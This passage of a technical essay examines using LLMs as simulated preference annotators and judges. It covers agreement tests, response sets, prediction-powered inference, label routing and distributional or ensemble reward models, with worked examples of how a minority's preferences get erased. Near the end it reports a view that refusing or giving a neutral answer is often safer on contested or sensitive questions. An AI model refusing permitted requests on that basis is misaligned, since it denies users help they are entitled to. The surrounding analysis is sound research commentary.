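3. Subtract a cost allowance $\varepsilon$ from the rater's average, because model labels are cheaper, and use a t-test to check whether $\rho_j^f > \rho_j^h - \varepsilon$. The recommended allowance is 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for other skilled raters and 0.1 for crowdworkers.
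4. Repeat this for every rater, with a correction that keeps the expected proportion of false wins among the model's wins to 5%.
5. Compute the winning rate, the share of raters the model beats. A model with a winning rate of at least 0.5 passes.

To compare models with each other, Calderon and colleagues average $\rho_j^f$ over the raters and call the result the average advantage probability.

The test covered six models, the strongest being GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and ten datasets. On nine of the datasets, at least one model passed with at least one type of prompt. The table shows the best model on four of the datasets when the prompt contained no examples.

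| Task | Raters | Matches the majority's label | Average advantage probability | Winning rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the better of two chat conversations (MT-Bench) | 3 experts | 68% | 0.77 | 0 |
| Rating emotional support for queer youth | 4 experts | 63% | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Finding narrative frames in climate articles | 4 skilled raters | 80% | 0.92 | 1.0 |
| Naming the relation between two words (16 options) | 8 crowdworkers | 39% | 0.74 | 0.5 |

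MT-Bench is the only one of the ten that consists of preference pairs, and the only one on which no model passed. This is weak evidence that models can't judge preferences, because each rater had labelled only about 82 items. Most items also had just two raters, so leaving one out meant comparing the model with a single person. Raters in the emotional support study had labelled 640 items each, which makes a real advantage much easier to detect.

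Passing also depends heavily on the allowance, $\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon$ below 0.05, every model tested failed on every dataset but one, and above 0.3 nearly all of them passed. An overall pass can also hide failures. The emotional support ratings cover ten qualities, and when the researchers tested these separately, all the models passed on sensitivity but failed on four other qualities.

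Other researchers now use the test to justify automatic grading. *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (2026) reports that at least one combination of model and prompt passed for 90 of 103 criteria for grading students' answers in economics and medicine. But the study covered about 56 combinations per criterion, and only 42% of all combinations passed, so the 90-of-103 result applies only to someone who finds a passing combination for each criterion.

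### Ten raters who split seven to three

Suppose ten people judge 100 pairs of replies, and in every pair the same seven prefer one reply and the same three prefer the other. One simulated annotator always gives the majority's answer. Another answers at random, with a 70% chance of choosing the majority's reply, so over many pairs its labels reflect the seven-to-three split.

When the test leaves out a majority rater, six of the remaining nine raters agree with both that rater and the majority imitator, so the two tie on every pair. When the test leaves out a minority rater, seven of the remaining nine agree with the imitator and only two with the rater.

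| | Majority imitator | Proportional annotator |
|---|---|---|
| Against each of the 7 majority raters | Ties on every pair | Ties on 70%, loses on 30% |
| Against each of the 3 minority raters | Wins on every pair | Wins on 70%, ties on 30% |
| Average advantage probability | 1.00 | 0.79 |
| Winning rate with $\varepsilon$ = 0.1 or 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| Winning rate with $\varepsilon$ = 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

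With any of the recommended allowances, the annotator that erases the minority beats all ten raters and passes, while the one that preserves the minority fails. Without an allowance, a tie doesn't count as a win, so the imitator beats only the three minority raters and fails as well. (Strictly, the t-test divides by zero here because the imitator's results never vary, but a little variation in real data would remove the problem.)

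The imitator gets a perfect score because, as Calderon and colleagues prove, the best possible judge under this test is the majority vote for labels and the average for numerical ratings. If five people give a response 5 and five give it 1, a judge that answers 3 beats all ten, although none of them considered the response average. Rewarding that answer makes sense if every item has a true answer that raters sometimes miss, as in the paper's own simulations, but not if the two halves want different things.

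Calderon and colleagues recommend an allowance below 0.1 and more items when agreement among raters is low. This advice would apply to the ten raters, whose agreement is only about 0.07, where 0 is chance. But the imitator passes with any allowance above zero. The advice would also stop applying once the data included easier questions. If all ten raters agree on half the pairs and split seven to three on the rest, their agreement rises to 0.53, and the imitator still beats all of them.

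In an appendix on subjective tasks, the paper accepts that minority opinions should count and suggests three changes. One is to give more weight to certain items, such as those where a single rater notices something offensive. This can't help here because the imitator ties or wins on every pair, so it can't lose under any weighting.

Another suggestion is to give more weight to raters from minority groups. If each of the three minority raters counts between two and 3.5 times as much as each of the seven majority raters, then whichever rater is left out, most of the remaining weight belongs to raters who disagree with them. Every annotator then passes, including one that flips a coin. Above 3.5 times, the majority imitator fails, but a minority imitator, which always picks the minority's reply, passes. No weight lets the proportional annotator pass while both imitators fail.

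The remaining suggestion is to change the scoring rule, for example by counting missed hate speech more heavily. This can work when the developer knows which label the minority tends to give. Preference pairs may have no such label, since the minority could prefer the first response on one prompt and the second on the next. Calderon and colleagues call for different methods where disagreement is inherent to the task.

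### A newer test without fixed raters

The original test needs the same people to label every item, which preference datasets rarely have. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. It repeatedly draws a random set of items and, say, three human labels for each, replaces one of the three with the model's label, and measures how agreement among them changes. By default, the model passes if it increases disagreement by no more than 10%, allowing for sampling error. The researchers tried 18 models on 20 datasets, though not in every combination. Models passed in 71 of 201 cases with step-by-step reasoning, and in 95 when each case used the best of five prompting techniques.

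With the ten raters, the proportional annotator does better on this test, but the imitator still scores higher. Two human raters agree on 53% of the divided pairs on average. Average agreement within a panel of two people and one annotator is 64% with the imitator and 56% with the proportional annotator. Both annotators could pass with enough pairs, but a developer who follows the paper's advice and picks the model with the highest panel agreement will choose the imitator. The test also replaces only one label in three. If the developer then replaces all three with the imitator's, the dataset will show no disagreement.

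Omar and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. They designed the test for the signal that raters share, recommend it only where human agreement is at least 0.2, and warn that a model can pass without being aligned with a smaller group. To check for this, they propose running the test separately within each group. An annotator that always picks the secular reply to the grieving user would then fail among devout raters if most of them prefer the religious one. Separate runs would still miss any minority whose preferences don't follow a recorded trait.

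Agreement tests are more convincing when the task is to classify text by written rules. Nakamura and colleagues found that recent models agreed with careful human coders about as often as the coders agreed with each other, while crowdworkers agreed with the coders much less often. The researchers see little reason to prefer human coding on quality alone. A developer who replaces inattentive crowdworkers with a good model on such a task probably gets better labels. This doesn't apply to the cat replies, because no rule decides the answer there.

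### When a rater would accept either response

So far, each label has stood for a definite preference. But a single rater may consider more than one answer to an item reasonable, which Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) call rating indeterminacy in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*. A forced-choice question makes the rater pick one answer anyway. The alternative is to ask for a response set, which contains every answer the rater would accept.

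Let the vector $\theta$ hold the shares of raters with each response set. The shares that a forced-choice question produces are

$$O = F\,\theta$$

where $F$ contains the probability that someone with a given response set picks each option. The share of raters who would accept each option is

$$\Omega = \Lambda\,\theta$$

where $\Lambda$ simply records which options belong to which set. Guerdan and colleagues prove that nobody can recover $\theta$ from $O$ unless the question tells raters exactly what to do when several answers seem right. Otherwise infinitely many populations fit the same forced choices. The table gives three invented ones for the cat replies.

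| | Population 1 | Population 2 | Population 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept only the longer reply | 70% | 40% | 0% |
| Accept both | 0% | 60% | 70% |
| Accept only the shorter reply | 30% | 0% | 30% |
| How those who accept both choose | – | Evenly | Always the longer |
| **Forced choices for the longer reply** | **70%** | **70%** | **70%** |
| Accept the longer reply | 70% | 100% | 70% |
| Accept the shorter reply | 30% | 60% | 100% |

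In the second population, a model that always gives the longer reply upsets nobody. In the third, it gives 30% of people a reply they reject, although everyone would have accepted the shorter one. Even with a perfect simulation of the forced choices, a developer could not tell which of these populations the users resemble.

Guerdan and colleagues tested how much this affects the choice of a judge, using 11 rating tasks on qualities such as toxicity, relevance and factual consistency. They gave the judges each task in both formats, ten times per item. The judges differed widely in how they turned a response set into a single answer. When a judge's forced choice on a summary's fluency was "not fluent", the chance that its response set also contained "fluent" ranged from 10% to 53% across judges.

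The researchers then ranked the judges by the usual agreement with forced choices and by a comparison of response sets. The response-set comparison used the squared difference between the share of people and the share of judge answers that included each option. They checked which ranking picked better judges for deciding which outputs to block and for estimating how common a property is. For toxicity, Claude 3.5 Sonnet came first on forced choices and Mistral Small came second to last. Mistral Small came first on response sets, and Claude's decisions to block or allow outputs matched people's 30% less well than Mistral Small's did. In the final version of the study, with nine models, Guerdan and colleagues report that judges chosen by forced-choice agreement perform up to 31% worse than those chosen with response sets.

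The datasets contain no response sets from people, so these figures depend on an assumption about how often a person who answered "not toxic" would also have accepted "toxic". The researchers varied that probability over the range they had measured in the judges. When it was low, the best forced-choice measure, which compares whole distributions, did almost as well as response sets. The gap became substantial only when the probability reached about 20–30%. The study shows that forced choices can lead a developer to choose the wrong judge, but how often this happens depends on how people would have answered.

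Its advice is still practical. A developer can add a clearly defined "tie" or "maybe" option, or ask raters to select every acceptable answer, although this takes them more effort. A developer who already has forced-choice ratings can recover most of the benefit by collecting both forced-choice and select-all answers on about 100 items. That estimate assumes that raters with several acceptable answers pick one in similar ways, which may be wrong for a minority whose members habitually give the answer they think the developer wants.

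Response sets don't automatically protect a minority either. In the blocking task, the developer chooses a threshold $\tau$ and blocks a comment if at least that share of raters would accept the label "toxic". If 30% would, the developer blocks the comment at a threshold of 25% but not at 50%. However good the judge is, the developer still has to decide how much the minority counts.

### What a test for minorities would measure

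Comparing shares instead of single labels reverses the result for the ten raters. On each divided pair, the majority imitator chooses the more popular reply 100% of the time instead of 70%, an error of 30 points. The proportional annotator's error approaches zero as it gives more answers. The distribution measures described earlier are therefore better than agreement for a replacement test, but the developer needs many human labels on each pair to estimate people's own shares.

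The result also needs a human baseline. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) compares the votes of nine model judges with 100 human labels per item on whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The average distance between the two distributions, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.19 for the third of items on which people agreed most and 0.35 for the third on which they agreed least. The paper attributes this to judges that make the same errors and settle on a single answer. But part of the distance comes from having only nine votes. If people split 50, 30 and 20% over the three answers, nine randomly chosen people would differ from the full distribution by about 0.18 on average. A developer can measure the human baseline directly by setting some raters aside and comparing their distance from the remaining raters with the simulator's.

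A test must also give people and models the same task. In *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025) describe how researchers validated model judges on SummEval, a set of human ratings of summaries. The original raters compared five summaries at a time and scored each from 1 to 5. Later studies had models judge one summary or a pair, on scales such as 1–3 or 1–100, and one study did not define fluency. Chehbouni and colleagues add that when raters are very uncertain, the correlation between a model and people can look better than it should.

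The developer should report errors on contested pairs separately, since a large number of easy pairs can hide them. Half of the raters should be used to pick the contested pairs and the other half to score the simulator. Otherwise, some pairs will count as contested only because a few people misclicked, and a simulator will be penalized for correctly predicting agreement on them.

Each group needs its own result too, and the simulator should have to pass on the worst of them. Let $p_{d,g}$ be the share of group $g$ that prefers the first response in pair $d$, and $\hat p_{d,g}$ the simulator's estimate. A worst-group threshold $\delta$ requires

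$$\max_g \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{d \in D}\big|p_{d,g} - \hat p_{d,g}\big| \le \delta$$

An error of 40 points for a group that makes up 5% of raters would add only two points to an ordinary average, but it determines this result. However, small samples produce large errors by chance. If ten people per group judge each 70–30 pair, even a perfect simulator will appear to be wrong by 11 points on average. With 100 people per group, the average apparent error is just under four points. A developer who recruits ten people per group and sets $\delta$ at five points will therefore reject every simulator. If the developer raises $\delta$ to 15 to compensate, the test may accept a simulator that has missed a real minority.

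### How many raters it takes

A reasonable minimum for such a test is to tell a 30% minority from a 10% one on a single pair. If the developer decides in advance how many dissenters count as evidence of the larger minority, the binomial distribution gives the chance of mistaking either minority for the other.

| Raters | Dissenters required | Chance of mistaking a 10% minority for 30% | Chance of missing a 30% minority |
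|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 5% | 65% |
| 10 | 3 | 7% | 38% |
| 25 | 6 | 3% | 19% |
| 41 | 8 | 5% | 5% |

With four raters per pair, as in MultiPref, the test would miss the 30% minority about two times in three. Detecting it four times in five takes 25 raters, and 41 are needed to keep the chances of missing it and of rejecting a correct estimate each below 5%. So if a simulator estimates that 10% of people prefer the shorter cat reply, and eight or more of 41 raters choose it, the estimate is very probably too low.

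These numbers assume that raters never choose the wrong response by accident. With the 20% error rate used earlier, a 10% minority would produce dissent in 26% of labels ($0.1 \times 0.8 + 0.9 \times 0.2$) and a 30% minority in 38%. The difference shrinks from 20 points to 12, and keeping the chance of each mistake below 5% takes about 160 raters, so careful raters are worth paying for.

Comparing two groups also takes more raters, because both shares are uncertain. If 30% of one group and 10% of another prefer the shorter reply, the developer needs about 62 people from each for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If a group makes up 5% of the population, a random sample would need about 1,240 people to include 62 of its members, so the developer should recruit from the group directly.

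A test needs this many raters on only a sample of the pairs in a training set. The 12-country study of AI behaviour paid roughly $1.60 per label. At that rate, 41 raters on each of 100 pairs would cost about $6,600, and the same money would cover 1,025 pairs with four raters each. The larger sample would be enough to estimate the average level of dissent precisely, but an average of 20% could mean that one person in five dissents on every pair, or that half the pairs are unanimous and the other half split 60 to 40.

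## Combining human and simulated labels so that disagreement survives

A developer who has paid people to label a few hundred pairs can use those labels to test a simulated annotator, to correct its results, or to replace its labels where it does worst. Disagreement survives only if some of the human labels go to pairs people disagree about and the reward model can represent that disagreement.

### Correcting an average with a few human labels

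Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses a small set of human labels to measure a model's average error and subtract it. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, set out the basic version for a choice between two responses. The simulator labels $n$ pairs alone, and both the simulator and people label another $m$ pairs. Let $S_n$ and $S_m$ be the shares of the two sets in which the simulator picks the longer reply, and $H_m$ the share of the second set in which people pick it. The estimated share of human choices that go to the longer reply is

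$$\hat\theta = S_n - (S_m - H_m)$$

Suppose the simulator picks the longer reply in 90% of 10,000 pairs. On another 400 pairs, labeled by both the simulator and people, the simulator picks the longer reply 88% of the time and people pick it 68% of the time. The simulator overstates the preference by 20 points, so the corrected estimate is 90% minus 20 points, or 70%. If the developer chose the 400 pairs at random, this estimate is right on average however bad the simulator is.

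Being right on average doesn't make the estimate precise. If the simulator picks the longer reply with probability $p$, disagrees with people on a share $D$ of pairs and is off by $b$ on average, the variance is

$$\frac{p(1-p)}{n} + \frac{D - b^2}{m}$$

If the simulator and people disagreed on 120 of the 400 pairs, the standard error is 2.6 points. The 400 human labels alone would give 2.3, so adding 10,000 simulated labels made the estimate slightly less precise. A refined version, PPI++, avoids this by multiplying the simulator's contribution by a weight $\lambda$ chosen to minimise the variance. The best weight in this example is about 0.3, and the simulated labels then add as much precision as about 17 extra human labels. Chen and colleagues prove that with two-way labels, no estimator of this kind can do better in large samples. If the simulator had disagreed with people on only 40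 pairs, 20 in each direction, its labels would have added as much precision as another 400 human labels.

If a simulator always picks the longer reply, its labels cancel out of the formula and leave the average of the human labels. The method is therefore safe against a simulator that ignores the minority, but it saves money only if the simulator predicts on which pairs people will choose differently.

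The method also corrects only the total, leaving the individual labels unchanged. A developer can learn that people prefer the shorter reply in 30% of choices, but not in which pairs, and a reward model trained on the original simulated labels would still learn from their errors. The guarantee covers only the population that the raters came from. Suppose devout people are 10% of users but none of the raters, and that 90% of them and 20% of everyone else prefer a religious reply. The true share is 27%, but the estimate will approach 20%, and more labels will make it look more certain without correcting it.

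Sites that rank chat models often show people the comparisons expected to be most informative, rather than choosing them at random. In *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback*, Sargent, Sun and colleagues (2026) correct for this by weighting each vote by the inverse of the probability that its comparison was shown, so a vote on a comparison with a 10% chance of being shown counts ten times. The method cut evaluation costs by up to 53% in their synthetic experiments. They also prove that unless the LLM judge is perfect, the site has to keep showing people some comparisons at random for its confidence intervals to stay reliable. The theorem doesn't protect small groups, because it concerns a single ranking for everybody. But similar reasoning applies to them, because a developer can't correct the simulator's error on a kind of pair that people have no chance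 of labelling.

### More labels for the groups a model predicts badly

In *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks*, Mehrotra, Visokay and Gligorić (2026) estimate a separate average for each group of raters instead of one for everybody. Their method, Perspective-Driven Inference, starts by collecting some human labels at random. A small statistical model then learns to predict the language model's squared error from rater traits such as age, gender and education. The next batch of human labels comes disproportionately from raters for whom the predicted error is high, and the prediction improves after each batch. Inverse-probability weights correct for the uneven sampling.

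The researchers tested this on 1,000 politeness ratings of emails, with a budget of 200 human labels and GPT-5.2 as the annotator. The table shows the average error, in percentage points, in each age group's estimate over 20 trials. The last column gives the share of trials in which the confidence interval for people aged 50 and over contained their true average.

| Method | 18–34 | 35–49 | 50 and over | Average | Interval correct, 50 and over |
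|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 alone | 4.10 | 6.88 | 11.46 | 7.48 | 90% |
| GPT-5.2 with examples | 2.45 | 3.81 | 16.31 | 7.52 | 75% |
| GPT-5.2 with personas | 3.58 | 4.60 | 12.87 | 7.02 | 85% |
| Correction with random human labels | 2.93 | 2.49 | 13.63 | 6.35 | 85% |
| Perspective-Driven Inference | 5.51 | 4.58 | 11.23 | 7.10 | 95% |

The oldest group did better than with random labels, and the two younger groups did worse. The method is meant to make this trade, but the evidence for the gain is weak. The oldest group received 12 labels on average instead of nine. The difference between 85% and 95% is two trials out of 20, and the "true" average for this group comes from only about 46 ratings. GPT-5.2 without any human labels was almost as accurate for this group.

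Human correction mattered far more on a second task, rating offensiveness. GPT-5.2 alone was wrong by 28 points for the oldest group. Random human labels reduced the error to 5.6 points and targeting them reduced it to 5.2, so nearly all of the improvement came from adding human labels and very little from targeting them.

Mehrotra and colleagues also simulated 10,000 labels, 90% from one group and 10% from another. They made the language model's labels by flipping the human ones at a different rate for each group. Targeted sampling gave better estimates for the small group, while random sampling gave slightly better ones for the large group. Targeted sampling's advantage was clearest when the small group was under 10% of the data and the model's error rates differed by more than 20 percentage points. They describe the effect of budget inconsistently, reporting in the main text an advantage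 when people label at least 20% of the data, but in an appendix that the advantage is largest when the budget is small.

Suppose a developer has 500 human labels to allocate across such a population, and the simulator gets 10% of the large group's labels and 40% of the small group's wrong. Random sampling gives the small group about 50 human labels, while sampling in proportion to error gives it about 154. If 70% of the small group prefer the longer reply, the standard error of that share falls from 6.5 points to 3.7, using the human labels alone. The large group's standard error rises only from 2.2 points to 2.5.

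Targeting helps only if the simulator's error varies between the recorded groups. Mehrotra and colleagues found no significant variation in an irony dataset or a hate speech dataset, so they didn't run the method on either, since it could only have fitted noise. They recommend checking the first random batch for such variation before deciding whether to target. If the people who prefer the shorter cat reply are spread evenly across all groups, the error is the same in every group and targeting doesn't help them. The method also sends extra labels to groups whose members merely disagree with each other, because it can't distinguish that disagreement from simulator error.

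In large samples, the confidence intervals are valid for each group that the developer has defined and sampled. The method gives no estimate for a group missing from the rater pool, and people whose trait nobody recorded are counted in another group's average. The researchers leave using the method in RLHF to future work.

### Sending pairs to people or to a model

Routing works on individual labels instead of averages. The developer decides whether a person or a language model should label each preference pair. Miranda and colleagues proposed this for preference data in 2024, and later methods look for the pairs that a model is likely to get wrong.

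In *RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025), a language model labels every pair, and a reward model learns from those labels. The researchers then sort the pairs by the reward margin in favour of the language model's choice. They keep the label where the margin is large. Where it is strongly negative, the label contradicts the pattern in the rest of the data, so they flip it without human review. People label the pairs in between, starting with those closest to the flipped ones, and the process repeats with a new reward model. Xu and colleagues report matching the accuracy of fully human labels on two datasets with 6–7% of the human work.

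This procedure finds pairs on which the language model departs from its usual choices, and these may be quite different from the pairs that divide people. If the language model always picks the longer, warmer reply to a grieving user, the reward model learns that pattern and gives such pairs a large margin, so people rarely review them. If the language model picks the shorter reply once, the procedure may flip that label automatically. The researchers do have people check a sample of the large-margin pairs, but it is less than 0.1% of the data. In a dataset of 100,000 pairs, of which 1% concern religion, that sample would contain about one religious pair at most.

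Whether a router trained for average accuracy sends contested pairs to people depends on how the developer measures accuracy. Suppose a simulator picks the longer of the two cat replies. If the developer treats whatever label a person would give as the truth, the simulator is wrong 30% of the time on this pair, compared with 5% on a pair that splits 95 to 5, so the router sends the contested pair to a person. But if the developer measures accuracy against somebody else's choice, the simulator's label is right 70% of the time and a single person's label only 58%. A router trained on this measure would keep contested pairs away from people, because their labels lower its score. If the developer measures accuracy against the majority's choice, the simulator is always right on this pair, and there is even less reason to send it to a person.

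In practice, model errors and human disagreement overlap only partly. *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026) compared an LLM judge with five human labels per item. With labels reduced to two options, the judge matched the winning label 80% of the time when three or four people had agreed, and about 76% when only two had. A router that selects likely errors would therefore pick out contested items only slightly more often than others.

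A model's own uncertainty may be a better signal if the model has a way to express it. In *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy* (2026), models could answer that a question about a court opinion was hard to decide, and they did so more often when three human annotators had disagreed. But when GPT-5.6-Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 differed from people, they most often gave the opposite answer instead of answering that the question was hard to decide. A router that relied on that answer would miss many of their disagreements with people.

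Even when a contested pair reaches a person, one vote can't show that it is contested. For the cat replies, there is a 70% chance that the person confirms the simulator's choice. To keep the disagreement, the developer has to send such pairs to several people and store all their votes. The developer also has to send some pairs at random, which may reveal contested pairs that the router misses.

### Human checks in Skywork-Reward-V2

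Liu and colleagues also used Skywork's pipeline, whose filtering stage was described earlier, to find where human judgment is most useful. In each of eight rounds, they tested the current reward model on pairs that people had labelled, then retrieved similar unlabelled pairs for language models to label. For each human-labelled pair, they retrieved $8(1-p)$ similar pairs, rounded up, if the reward model gave the human choice a probability $p$ above 0.5, and eight otherwise.

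This does direct attention to contested pairs. If the reward model gives the longer cat reply a probability of 70%, a human label for that reply adds three similar pairs, while a human label for the shorter one adds eight. But a group of language models then picks one winner for each added pair, so the additional pairs don't preserve the split.

A language model in the pipeline also rates how controversial each pair is, as low, medium or high, and people check the rating on the pairs they label. In the first stage, 73.8% of pairs were rated low, 20.0% medium and 6.2% high. Liu and colleagues use the rating to vary the data and to give annotators different guidelines. They could also have used it to decide which pairs need several raters, but they would first have had to check that people disagree more about the pairs rated high.

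The guidelines make these human labels more useful for training but less informative about preferences. When annotators saw only the conversation and the two responses, their labels raised the reward model's average benchmark score by 0.4 points. Adding the machine-written attributes and guidelines increased the gain to 1.1 points, and the full protocol, which also let annotators use search engines and other language models, increased it to 3.2. The annotators were applying a standard for each pair instead of saying what they liked. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that this may not fully capture minority preferences. A developer could therefore have a million human-checked pairs without knowing how people divide on any of them.

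### Rewards with a spread

Once the developer has several votes per pair, the reward model needs a way to represent them. Zhang and colleagues, who counted the diverging pairs in MultiPref and HelpSteer2, gave each response a distribution of scores, with a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$. The difference between two responses then follows a bell curve:

$$r_A - r_B \sim \mathcal{N}\big(\mu_A - \mu_B,\; \sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 - 2\rho\,\sigma_A\sigma_B\big)$$

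The correlation $\rho$, used only in training, is higher for pairs that more raters called a tie. Differences between −0.5 and 0.5 count as a tie, those up to 1.5 in either direction as a slight preference, and larger ones as a significant preference. Training brings the predicted shares of these five answers close to the shares among raters. The table shows two pairs with the same average difference of 0.5 but different spreads.

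| Standard deviation of the difference | Significantly A | Slightly A | Tie | Slightly B | Significantly B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2% | 48% | 48% | 2% | 0% |
| 2 | 31% | 19% | 19% | 15% | 16% |

In the first pair hardly anyone feels strongly, while in the second nearly half do, in opposite directions. An ordinary reward margin could be the same for both. The fixed thresholds also make it possible to determine the scale of the spread, which, as described earlier, can't be done from votes for a winner alone. However, raters have to say how strong their preference is.

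Zhang and colleagues flagged a pair as divisive if its spread was large compared with the difference in means. The detection scores reported earlier for these models are AUROC values, the chance that a strongly divided pair ranks above one that isn't. On MultiPref, the new model scored 0.62, which was 0.16 higher than an ordinary reward model, and it predicted individual choices just as well. On HelpSteer2, the gain was about as large for the best variant. This variant predicted the probability of each rating from 1 to 5, so it can represent a response that half the raters love and half hate, which a bell curve can't.

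The gain is real, but it starts from a baseline slightly worse than guessing. Suppose 11% of pairs are strongly divisive, as in MultiPref, and the developer sends the 20% that the model scores as most divisive to more raters. If the scores follow bell curves, an AUROC of 0.62 means this catches about a third of the strongly divisive pairs, and fewer than one in five of the flagged pairs is strongly divisive. This is better than choosing at random but far from reliable.

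The predicted spread may be wrong, and it describes only the people who rated the training data. If none of them wanted a religious reply, nothing in the data would lead the model to predict a wide spread for one. The outcome also depends on how the developer uses the flags. Zhang and colleagues suggest that developers could remove divisive pairs from training or treat them specially, but removing them would discard the minority's votes along with the majority's.

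### An ensemble that splits as people do

Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, train several reward models instead of one. Each reward model $r_j$ has a weight $\alpha_j$, and the weights add up to 1. For a prompt $x$ and responses $y_1$ and $y_2$, the ensemble's predicted share for $y_1$ is the total weight of the reward models that score it higher:

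$$\hat p(x,y_1,y_2) = \sum_{j=1}^{k} \alpha_j \,\mathbf{1}\big[r_j(x,y_1) > r_j(x,y_2)\big]$$

If $p^*$ is the true share of people who prefer $y_1$, the ensemble is $\varepsilon$-pairwise calibrated when

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat p - p^*)^2\big] \le \varepsilon$$

averaged over prompts and pairs of responses. For the cat replies, perfect calibration means that reward models with a combined weight of 0.7 prefer the longer one.

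An ensemble has a major advantage over a single reward model with an accurate margin. In the earlier calculation, strong optimisation on a 70% preference almost eliminated the shorter reply. With an ensemble, the developer can train a separate chat model on each reward model, as strongly as they like, and then choose among the chat models in proportion to their weights, so the shorter reply still appears 30% of the time.

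The ensemble can be small. If a developer could copy the preferences of $k$ randomly chosen people, the expected squared error on a pair would be $p^*(1-p^*)/k$, which is at most $1/(4k)$. So 25 reward models are enough for a typical error of 10 percentage points. Halpern and colleagues prove that the necessary number grows only in proportion to $1/\varepsilon$. Their proof shows that a good small ensemble exists, but it doesn't show that training will find one. They also prove that finding a perfect ensemble is computationally intractable in general, assuming P ≠ NP.

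Their practical method adds one reward model at a time, training each on the error left by the previous ones, and then readjusts the weights. On four datasets, ensembles of two to four models had a lower calibration error than is possible for any single model that always sides with the majority. That error is easy to beat. On a 70–30 pair, always siding with the majority gives a squared error of 0.09, while always predicting an even split gives 0.04, and an ordinary reward model with a margin of 0.85 would have no error. The results show that the method learns something about how votes divide, but not that it predicts those divisions better than one reward model trained on the same vote shares.

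The guarantee also gives small minorities little protection, because it limits only the average squared error. If 5% of people prefer the religious reply on every pair and the ensemble gives them no weight, the error is only $0.05^2$, or 0.0025. Missing half the population on one pair in a hundred produces the same average error. Such an omission can also be hard to detect in the data. With four raters, chance alone adds $0.7 \times 0.3 / 4$, or about 0.05, to the measured error on a 70–30 pair, about 20 times the error from ignoring the 5% minority. If the sample includes no one from the minority, leaving them out doesn't increase the measured error at all.

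To keep extreme viewpoints out of the ensemble, Halpern and colleagues deliberately allow a further loss. They show how to remove reward models that disagree with people unusually often, and prove a limit on how much this can harm calibration. Where people mostly agree, such a rule can also remove the views of a small group that differs from the rest on many questions. In MultiPref, where on average only 63% of raters chose the majority's response, the rule would remove hardly any models. Even the best single model there disagrees with raters about 37% of the time, and a model must disagree at least twice as often to count as an outlier.

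### Simulated disagreement as a margin

A cheaper approach keeps the existing human labels and asks a language model how contested each pair is. Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Binary*, had Llama 3 70B judge each pair ten times. If $k$ of the ten answers favour the first response, they set

$$m = \frac{|k-5|}{5}$$

so $m$ is 1 for a unanimous result, 0.4 for seven to three and 0 for an even split. The loss for a human label becomes

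$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l) - m\big)$$

The reward model now has to put a wider gap between the two responses when the simulated answers agree.

The researchers tested this on 150 pairs. The correlation between the reward model's predictions and the estimated human split rose from 0.57 to 0.63 for prompts with more than one good answer, and hardly changed for prompts with one right answer. It rose most on pairs from PRISM and fell on two of the six datasets. With only 25 pairs per dataset, some of these changes are probably due to chance. The human split was also only an estimate, by three annotators, of how ten people would divide.

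The new term can't recover an accurate share from one-sided labels. If every human label is for the longer cat reply, the best margin is infinite for any $m$. With the heavier penalty on large scores from the earlier example, the best margin is 3.9 for $m=0$, 4.2 for $m=0.4$ and 4.7 for $m=1$. All three correspond to predictions of at least 98% for the longer reply. The term makes the contested pair's margin somewhat smaller than the others, but still far above 0.85.

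The method also fails where the simulator's predictions about a minority are least accurate. The researchers' sampling procedure drops the least likely answers once the others add up to 90%, so if a simulator answers with a single token and gives the longer reply a probability of 95%, it would choose that reply ten times out of ten. The pair would then get the maximum $m$ of 1, and training would widen the gap most on a question where 30% of people disagree. Padmakumar and colleagues present the method as a stopgap for developers who can't afford to collect new votes, and warn that synthetic labels may misrepresent users.

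### Acting on a divided reward

Even with enough votes and a reward model that reproduces them, the developer still has to decide how to answer the grieving user. Halpern and colleagues describe three ways to use their ensemble. The system can show answers from several chat models or merge them into one, choose the chat model that fits what the user has said they want, or pick a chat model at random according to the weights.

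Picking at random preserves variety across many users, but for the cat replies it gives only 58% of people the one they prefer. Choosing by user works better if the system knows something about the person. However, the ensemble learns from anonymous votes, so its members don't correspond to known groups. Someone would have to find out what each member favours before matching it to a user. Showing a religious and a secular reply side by side may help someone who asks how to mourn, but two competing condolences would be odd for someone who has just written that they miss their cat. On highly contested or sensitive issues, Halpern and colleagues think a neutral answer or a refusal is often safer than any of these.

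A chat model can also ask the user what they want. This seems reasonable when an unclear prompt causes the disagreement, but automatic evaluation may penalise it. Zhang and colleagues used their reward model to find the 50 most divisive prompts in WildBench, a benchmark of real user requests that an LLM judge grades. In six cases, one of the chat models asked for clarification of an unclear request, and the judge preferred the other response in five.
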